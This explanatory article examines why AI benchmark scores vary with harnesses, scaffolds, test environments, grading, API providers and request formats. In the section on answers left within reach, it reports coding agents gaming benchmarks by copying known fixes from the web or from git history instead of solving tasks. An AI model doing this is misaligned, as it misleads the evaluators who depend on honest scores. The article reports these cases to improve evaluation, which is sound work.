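Readers can easily confuse Standard harness scores with adapter scores. ARC Prize's results page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 has 7.78% and GPT-6 has 99.95%. The GPT-5.6 score comes from the Standard harness, while the GPT-6 score matches GPT-6 Astra's result with the adapter. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

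That is still a very large improvement, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. The harness accounts for the last 37 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar memory features. That score was on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder, but the difference in difficulty is probably too small to explain why it fell more than 60 points short of 99.9%.

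### Safety scores move too

Developers mostly test safety by sending questions directly to a model, although many people use models inside agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether safety scores from direct questions also hold inside agents. It tested six models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick) on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained.

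Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

- **Direct:** one API call, with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model could reason and call simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the answers.

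Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The share was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, both within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent. It fell to 68.6% with map-reduce.

The small effect of ReAct is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool. This happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 responses with the relevant records. In the other three quarters or so, the model answered in one call, much as it did without a scaffold. Tools also help less on questions like these than in software repair, where the model cannot work without them.

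Map-reduce probably did badly because of how it passed on the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the parts mostly did not include the answer options, and only the final call reliably had them. On the truthfulness benchmark, the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave three calls the whole question and combined their answers. This scaffold got 772 safe or correct multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as without it. That suggests the missing information lowered map-reduce's scores, and that using several calls is not harmful in itself.

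The answer format also changed the scores. When Gringras let models answer freely instead of choosing from options, the share of unbiased answers on the bias benchmark rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, and the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. The different grading methods could explain part of the increase, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the free ones.

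Averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A developer who relied on the average would conclude that the scaffold was harmless for both.

Gringras also calculates that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The choice of benchmark was bound to explain much more, because models gave safe answers to about a third of the sycophancy questions and more than four fifths of the truthfulness questions. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether scaffolds matter.

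The study has other weaknesses. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered the average score by 5.6 points with that model excluded. A configuration error limited the scaffolded calls to 1,024 output tokens instead of the planned 2,048, which may have hurt some of them. Gringras wrote the scaffolds, which were simple and had no access to real files or accounts. The results are good evidence that a safety score can change with the scaffold, but they don't show how safely these models behave in commercial agents.

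### One standard scaffold or each developer's best

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring what is currently achievable. The two approaches can rank models differently. Using the Terminus-2 scaffold, CAIS found Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4, 56.7% to 50.5%, but GPT-5.4 leads 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own reports.

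A standard scaffold keeps the instructions, tools and limits the same, so differences in score are easier to attribute to the models. But the same scaffold can suit one model better than another. GPT-5.4 nano scores about 15 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex. OpenAI similarly complains that the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold puts its models at a disadvantage, because it trains them to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex.

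ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. This argument is reasonable for a test of general intelligence but less convincing for a coding benchmark, where most readers want to know how well a model would do their work.

A customised scaffold has the opposite problem, because its score also reflects the skill of the people who built it, and they may tune it to the benchmark to raise the score. The Decoder reported that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

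Customising the scaffold can raise a model's score substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model with a harness called Schema, which makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan.

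Schema's score also includes a selection step. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. This step relies on the official score, whereas a coding agent that writes three fixes and picks one has to choose without knowing the grade. Someone using a model for real work also has no official score with which to decide when to try again.

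The Provider Adapter falls between these two approaches. It changes how the model retains a conversation, but it contains no advice about the games, and its features are also useful for other long tasks. A good way to judge any customised scaffold is to run it on tasks its builders have not seen. Schema's published result uses only the public games, so it cannot show whether Schema would pass this test.

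Companies often update commercial products, so an evaluator who reruns the benchmark a month later may be testing different software. Setting up a separate product for each model also takes more work.

Evaluators who can afford it should run both kinds of scaffold and publish the results separately, as ARC Prize now does. Those who can afford only one should use a standard scaffold if they are comparing models, or the actual product if they are deciding whether to buy it. Either way, it is worth first trying to reproduce a developer's published score with the developer's own scaffold, as CAIS did. If the score can be reproduced but the standard scaffold gives a much lower one, the logs may show why. For example, many invalid tool calls would suggest that the tool format is unfamiliar to the model, and many unfinished attempts would suggest that the token limit is too low.

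## Setting up the test environment and the grading

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI judges that the test environment has a moderate effect on scores compared with the scaffold. It usually makes little difference, unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat on a large share of the tasks. Epoch AI did not measure this itself, but other groups have since done so, and their results mostly support this view for sound environments. However, environments that are broken or allow cheating have turned out to be common, even on well-known benchmarks.

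### Memory

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to compile a program or train a small model. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster of machines, the scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory limits.

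Each task runs in a container, an isolated package of software and files that shares a physical machine with other containers. The system that manages the containers reserves a certain amount of memory for each one, called the guaranteed allocation, and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a kill limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specified one number per task, and Anthropic's cluster used it for both settings. If that number was 4 GB, the cluster shut down a container that briefly needed 4.1 GB, which ended the agent's attempt. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

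Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and gave error rates for three of the settings:

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change |
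| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Memory beyond that level reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The other 2 or so points came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory.

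One of the tasks, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data science packages. With a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore changes what the task tests. Both versions are reasonable, but a tight limit favors economical agents and a generous one favors agents that make good use of heavy tools.

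Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers, with the kill limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that chance could explain any difference from the score under the strict limit. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the specification. This rule is sensible, but the choice of limit could still affect scores, which differed by almost 2 points across the moderate range of settings.

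Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less of it. Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. A single run would not reliably show a difference that small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs of the same agent. Assuming ten attempts per problem at each setting, a score near 75% and the even split of variance described earlier, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so 1.54 points falls just short of significance. However, the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely.

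A 6-point gain could lift the fifth entry on Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard, at 78.2%, above the first, at 83.4%. But the 6 points are the difference between two extremes, and evaluators who choose sensible limits will see much less. The effect is also well below the 11 and 15 points that Epoch AI gives for scaffolds, so "moderate" is a fair description of memory's effect. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

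### Time limits

Terminal-Bench also limits how long an agent can work on each task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

They also compared two scaffolds, Codex CLI and the plainer Terminus-2. At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With up to 32 times as much time, the gap for GPT-5.4 largely closed and the gap for mini shrank to 5 points. Terminus-2 mostly made the models slower, so they ran out of time on more tasks at the normal limit. Time limits may also explain part of the gap that CAIS measured between these two scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro.

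This complicates Epoch AI's ranking of the stages. An evaluator who varied only the scaffold would have attributed all 20 points to it, although most of them depended on a time limit that is part of the test environment.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the API responds. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but has not measured the effect. Token limits, such as those Epoch AI uses for SWE-bench Verified, avoid this problem. Evaluators who need a time limit can count how many failed attempts hit it. If many did, rerunning them with more time will show whether the agent was slow or stuck.

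### Tasks that will not run

Some tasks fail on an evaluator's machines whatever the model does. Their tests may need network access, for example, or the old version of a project may be incompatible with the packages the task specifies. Evaluators often leave such tasks out. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Epoch AI uses 484. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed its setup and used all 500.

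The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out make up 4.6% of the benchmark. A model that scores 75% on the other 477 would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed all 23, and 76.2% if it solved them all. Excluding 16 tasks, as Epoch AI did, can change a score by at most 3.2 points.

The real effect is probably much smaller, because tasks that are hard to run aren't necessarily hard to solve. Epoch AI found that excluding the 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark creators' own leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. For 11 of the 16, at least one run on an earlier version of that leaderboard had produced a working fix. Excluding a few tasks is acceptable if the evaluator lists them and chooses them before seeing which ones the model fails. Counting them as failures would be worse, since it would lower every model's score for reasons unrelated to the model.

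### Answers left within reach

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. A project's repository normally includes its full history, which the version control program git stores in a folder named .git. If an evaluator copies the repository without deleting the part of this history that contains the fix, the agent can look it up.

This happened with IQuest-Coder, a Chinese coding model with 40 billion parameters that appeared to beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that a developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment contained the full history, including future commits (saved changes), and that the model had read solutions from it. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the cause was outdated container images. The model's developers reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score from 81.4% to 76.2%.

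The correction suggests that only a small part of the model's score came from reading leaked solutions. Without the leak, the model still solved about three quarters of the tasks. Its score fell by 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 tasks, and some of that drop could be normal variation between runs. The Decoder's account makes it sound as if the model had read the solutions instead of solving the problems.

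Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking network access. Blocking network access matters more for recent models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by the coding company Cursor on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor had another model check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting, for signs that the agent had found the known answer. In 57% of the attempts the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the git history.

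Cursor then removed the history and blocked the network except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, sealing the environment also changed the order of the models:

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Difference |
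|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

Opus 4.6 ranks last of these four in the open environment and second in the sealed one. Some of the lost points may have been earned honestly, because the block also stops agents from reading documentation online. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

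A 20.7-point drop is larger than either scaffold effect in Epoch AI's post. It does not contradict the post, because Epoch AI made an exception for cheating. But "moderate" is a poor guide for any benchmark built from public code unless the evaluator has sealed the environment.

Sealing the test environment off from the internet is not always desirable, because people who use agents for real work usually let them search the web. Terminal-Bench has allowed internet access since version 3.0 and instructs agents not to look for solutions to the tasks. It calls this "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures. Evaluators who choose this approach should read some of the successful attempts, because a copied solution gets the same grade as an original one.

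### Grading by pattern, by test and by a second model

The simplest way to grade an answer is to match it against a pattern, as GPQA-Diamond programs do when they search a reply for the chosen letter. A pattern can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. In AutomationBench, which tests agents on business software, one check accepted a phone number only as a single fixed string, although people write the same number in several ways (AI Engineer, 2026). A looser pattern can accept a wrong answer. For example, one that accepts the first letter in brackets could pick up an option that the model mentioned only to reject it.

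Coding benchmarks usually grade with unit tests, small programs that run the changed code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The model cannot see the tests, and its fix must pass all of them.

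Free-form answers often need a second model as the grader. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, uses one to find the answer in each reply and compare it with the reference answer. The grader has to judge borderline cases, such as a reply that gives the right year but the wrong month when the question asked only for the year. Two evaluators using different graders can therefore publish different scores for identical replies.

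In tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, and it can affect what happens during the test as well as the grade. A simulated customer who forgets to mention an order number, or accepts the wrong refund, can make a competent agent fail. When Epoch AI compared providers on tau-bench, it used GLM-4.6 from the same provider for both roles. A low score could therefore mean that the provider had made the agent, the customer or both perform worse. To compare agents, an evaluator should keep the customer model and its provider fixed.

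Whoever reports a score that depends on a second model should at least name the exact model and include its instructions.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI meant SWE-bench Verified to have reliable tests, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second, more thorough check. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

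In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution did not need. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, is to make Python's type hints appear in diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails with an import error.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. For example, a task from sympy describes one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the developers' change had fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

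The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were difficult for o3 and therefore the most likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is already more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

If no model could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But a model can pass some of them if it saw the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Because of such faulty tests, the few points that developers compete over at the top of the scale can reflect memory rather than skill.

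Tests can also be too lenient, passing patches that are not good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of the original projects to review patches from five models, taken from Epoch AI's runs, along with the human fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the patches that passed the tests.

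OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its website. Cursor found that agents working on SWE-Bench Pro copied fixes from the web. That benchmark has since been revised, and the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) cites a second version subtitled "A cleaner, harder-to-game coding benchmark".

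### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The other response to faulty tasks is to repair them. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which changes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan led the work. AI agents collected user reports and records of past attempts, looked for faults and proposed repairs, and human maintainers made the decisions.

Buchanan and colleagues sort the faults into three kinds, and a task can have more than one. In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve tasks had drifted, because they relied on packages, websites or other outside material that had changed since the release. Eight had environment problems such as too little memory. The pass rates below are averages over all the agents in the study:

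| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

In the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. In the last task, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it gave credit for wrong outputs.

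The largest gain for any agent was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but the typical gain was much smaller. Across all 28 tasks, the changes in pass rate raised the average score by about 4.2 points, and the first five tasks in the table account for 3.4 of those points. The two weakest agents lost points, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them even after the repairs.

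The order of the agents hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is how many places each one moved. The result for 19 agents was 0.958. Solving for the sum gives Σ*d*² ≈ 48, which corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places. No agent moved more than three. A faulty benchmark can therefore still separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is a bad guide to the absolute level and to the order of close competitors.

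When instructions and tests disagree, either one can be changed. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which had earlier published its own corrected version of the benchmark, usually added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, which takes more work but avoids giving the agent part of the answer.

The AI auditors were helpful but could not have done the job alone. They flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 that the maintainers repaired, giving a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final release. Running each task's reference solution to see whether it still passes was simpler and caught drift more reliably. Any evaluator can do this before paying for a run.

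### When an old score still counts

Every repair raises the question of what to do with existing scores. Terminal-Bench introduced a rule for this with version 4.0, in which the position of the changed number shows how much work an update requires:

| Number that changes | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Anything the agent encounters, such as tasks, instructions, tools, memory or time | Rerun the agent |
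| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grading only | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect results | Reuse the score |

Regrading is possible because the agent and the grader have run in separate containers since version 3.0. When an attempt ends, the software saves the agent's files and copies them to the grader, so a corrected test can run on old work. This costs far less than running the agent again. The separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

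Version 4.0 required a rerun. It removed eight tasks, two because the newest models always solved them and two because solutions were public, and repaired 19 others. Its new memory and processor limits follow Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more than they need and then choosing a level that does not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page gives the number of tasks as 66, so each is worth 1.5 points.

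By this rule, version 2.1 should have been called 3.0, because it changed instructions and memory limits as well as tests. Scores from 2.0 and 2.1 are not comparable, even though the version numbers are close. Epoch AI's version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified setup fits the rule, because it changed the scaffold and the environments. Snorkel AI lists results for Terminal-Bench 4.1. If that version number follows the rule, anyone with saved work from 4.0 can regrade it to get a comparable score, but the published 4.0 percentage alone is not enough.

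## Choosing an API provider

After fixing the prompt, scaffold and environment, the evaluator still has to choose an API provider. A closed model is usually available only from its developer and perhaps a cloud partner. Open-weight models often have many providers, all offering nominally the same model.

### Epoch AI's provider experiment

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct 2507, and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (Thinking and 0905 Instruct). It ran gpt-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It tested each model on GPQA-Diamond through several providers, changing only the provider. It ran the 198 questions four times on each endpoint, for a total of 792 answers per endpoint. The program retried a request up to three times if it returned an error, and marked the question wrong if the last retry also failed.

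GLM-4.6 also took the Retail part of tau-bench, which needs many requests per task.

Every model's score depended on the provider, some more than others. The spread was striking for GLM-4.6. On Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers, as The Decoder reads it, Together and Fireworks reached around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud fell below 40%. Chance cannot explain that gap, because four runs per endpoint are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points, by the estimates given earlier for repeated runs. By the same estimates, the order of the endpoints near the top means little. Providers did noticeably better with Qwen3.

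Epoch AI got the Fireworks score of around 80% by using the company's own API. When it accessed Fireworks through OpenRouter instead, it ran into rate limits and empty answers. Some of the difference between providers in the chart therefore comes from how Epoch AI accessed them.

### What went wrong, and how it shows in a log

The table lists the faults that Epoch AI found and the usual sign of each in an evaluation log.

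| Fault | Where Epoch AI found it | Usual sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow; Fireworks through OpenRouter | An error (code 429) and no answer, often many in a row |
| Empty or cut-off answer | AtlasCloud, Mancer; Fireworks through OpenRouter | No error, but the text is blank or breaks off well below the output cap |
| Output cap lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | Many answers end at the same length, below the limit in the request |
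| Timeout | A few answers | The request ends at exactly the time limit, here 10 minutes |
| Endless repetition | Rare | The same passage repeats until the answer reaches the output cap |
| Reasoning effort lost on the way | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter | No error, but low, medium and high effort give the same scores |

A rate limit caps the number of requests a provider accepts in a given time. It is unrelated to the model's quality, and the evaluator can often avoid hitting it by sending fewer questions at once. Rate limits were a particular problem for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.

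Output caps and timeouts lower the scores of models that reason at length. Epoch AI excluded providers whose caps were too low for a model to show its ability, so the charts leave out some of the worst cases. For gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens on this benchmark, that removed Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* page (2026) lists average answer lengths and times for 150 models. In the November snapshot, 37 averaged more than 32,000 tokens per question and 25 averaged more than 10 minutes. Many individual answers must be longer than these averages, so an evaluator who leaves a 10-minute timeout in place will cut off some models while they are working normally.

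Faults that produce no error message are the most dangerous, because the run appears to have finished properly. Most APIs return a finish reason with each answer, normally "stop" if the model ended its answer and "length" if it hit the token limit. Counting these values and any blank answers takes a few lines of code and catches many of these faults.

The finish reason does not show whether the reasoning effort setting reached the model. Based on the gpt-oss-120b scores quoted earlier, an endpoint that always used medium effort would lower the score of a run labelled "high" by 7 points and raise the score of a run labelled "low" by 6. The simplest check is to send the same few questions at low and high effort and compare the lengths of the answers. If the lengths are about equal, the setting probably never reached the model.

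### How failed requests turn 80% into 40%

Let *f* be the share of questions that still have no usable answer after all retries, and let *a* be the accuracy on the rest. If every missing answer counts as wrong, then:

score = (1 − *f*) × *a*

A model that is 80% accurate scores 40% if half its answers are missing. Such failures alone could therefore explain the whole gap between the best and worst GLM-4.6 endpoints. They probably explain much of it, since Mancer and AtlasCloud are both on Epoch AI's list of providers that returned empty or cut-off answers.

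Three retries should prevent most losses if failures are independent. A question goes unanswered only if all four attempts fail, so if each attempt fails with probability *q*, the fraction of questions lost is *f* = *q*⁴. An endpoint that rejects half of all requests would lose 6% of the questions and score 75%. It would have to reject 84% of requests to lose half the questions.

Failed API requests tend to come in clusters. A provider that refuses a request because of a rate limit will probably refuse it again two seconds later, so waiting longer between retries helps more than adding retries. Retries also won't fix an empty answer marked as a success unless the evaluator's program checks for blank text.

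Using the formula backwards, to estimate the true score from the measured one, wrongly assumes that the missing questions are typical. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions, on which a model writes short answers and gets 95% right, and 100 hard ones, on which it writes long answers and gets 65% right. Its true score is 80%. If random failures remove half the answers, the score falls to about 40%. If a low output cap removes the 100 long answers instead, the model keeps 95 correct answers out of 200, or 47.5%.

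Dropping the failed questions does not fix this. In the second case the model would score 95%, because only easy questions would remain. An evaluator can safely drop failures only if they are unrelated to question difficulty, which is plausible for rate limits but not for output caps, timeouts or endless repetition.

Lost requests lower scores more on agent benchmarks, where a task can take many requests. If a task takes *k* requests and losing any one of them ruins it, the share of tasks unaffected is (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*, where *f* is now the share of requests lost. Losing 1% of requests lowers a GPQA-Diamond score by less than a point. With 40 requests per task, it would ruin about a third of the tasks, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. In Epoch AI's tau-bench test, the simulated customer also made requests, which gave each task even more chances to fail.

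### Whether an error should count as a wrong answer

The 80% and 40% are hard to interpret because the rule combines an endpoint's reliability with the quality of its answers. An endpoint that answers every question and gets 40% right is probably running the model incorrectly and needs repair. An endpoint that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right receives the same score, but it is probably overloaded and might be fine at a quieter time of day.

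Epoch AI acknowledges that this rule is not its normal policy, but defends it here because the aim was to evaluate providers and show how they complicate benchmarking. That is fair, since a company that buys access to GLM-4.6 cares whether it gets an answer at all, and an evaluator who has to rerun half a benchmark loses time and money. But the chart is poor evidence of how well each provider runs the model, and a reader who sees only "80% or 40% depending on the provider" will easily mistake it for that. It would have been clearer to report both the share of questions each endpoint answered and its accuracy on them. Epoch AI did release the data behind its charts.

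Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score on its public benchmark pages, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page documents exceptions for its mathematics benchmark. Since November 2025, its default settings have counted a run as complete even if up to 2% of the questions fail. Epoch AI accepted more failures for three models because it wanted results soon after their release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it retried each failed problem at least ten times before marking it wrong. With Grok 4, it sent problems with network errors or timeouts straight to grading, where they generally counted as wrong.

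The last two columns of this table work out what the scores would have been under other assumptions:

| Model and problem set | Lost to errors | Published score | Lost problems left out | All lost problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 21 of 290 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 10 of 290 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 48 | 19% | 20% | 25% |
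| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 8 of 48 | 2% | 3% | 19% |

The errors hardly matter for Gemini 3 Pro on the larger set. Grok 4's score could range from 2% to 19%, but the upper end is unrealistic because it assumes a model that solved one of the other 40 problems would have solved all eight lost ones. Epoch AI published the number of lost problems, so readers can judge how much the errors matter.

OpenRouter does the opposite on its page, including only successful runs from the most recent 90 days. This keeps outages out of the scores, but some entries still look like faults. The lowest score is 10.3%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, even though the model wrote an average of 11,800 tokens per question. Most likely, an output cap cut off its answers or the grader could not read their format.

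### Newly released models

Epoch AI concludes that providers serve new models worse than established ones, and that the bugs get fixed over time. Its own comparison is weak evidence for this. GLM-4.6 came out only about two months after the Qwen3 version in the test. GLM-4.6 can also reason at length before answering, while that Qwen3 version has no separate reasoning mode. The Qwen3 version probably wrote shorter answers, so caps and timeouts would have cut off less.

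The conclusion is still likely to be right, because closed models have had the same problem. Epoch AI had an unusual number of API errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro shortly after their releases, and timeouts and network errors with Grok 4 in July 2025. It had no such problems when it later reran Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a large developer's API can therefore be unreliable just after a model's release.

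The timing is unfortunate for evaluators because people most want an independent score in the first days after a release. An early result for an open-weight model is best treated as provisional. If it is well below the developer's figure, the evaluator should rerun the benchmark a few weeks later before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

### The request format

Nearly every provider accepts requests in the style of Chat Completions, an API format that OpenAI introduced in 2023, so the same code works for almost any model. The format represents a conversation as a list of messages.

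The standard list has no place for the model's private reasoning. This cannot explain any of the spread in GLM-4.6's scores on GPQA-Diamond, where each question takes one request, but it can matter a lot for an agent. Suppose a customer wants to return two items, and the model works out that the shop's rules allow a refund for only one. It then calls a tool to look up the order. The next request contains the customer's message and the order details but not that reasoning, so the model has to work through the rules again and may reach a different result.

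OpenAI's newer format, the Responses API, keeps a model's reasoning from one request to the next. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5% better on tau-bench with it than with Chat Completions, purely because of the preserved reasoning. Evaluators could not get the same gain by pasting the reasoning back in themselves, because OpenAI does not show customers the full reasoning. The API either stores it or returns an encrypted copy for the evaluator's program to send back.

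The 3% gain on SWE-bench that Epoch AI mentions comes from OpenAI's guide to switching formats, which describes it as an internal result with the same prompt and setup. If the 3% is relative to a score near 70%, the gain is only about 2 points. As described earlier, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point difference between agents on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each, so OpenAI's result is weak evidence unless it ran the comparison many times.

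The largest claimed effect is from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer that noticed customers getting poor results from its open-weight model MiniMax-M2 within a week of launch. It compared scores with earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 points |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 points |
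| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 points |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 points |

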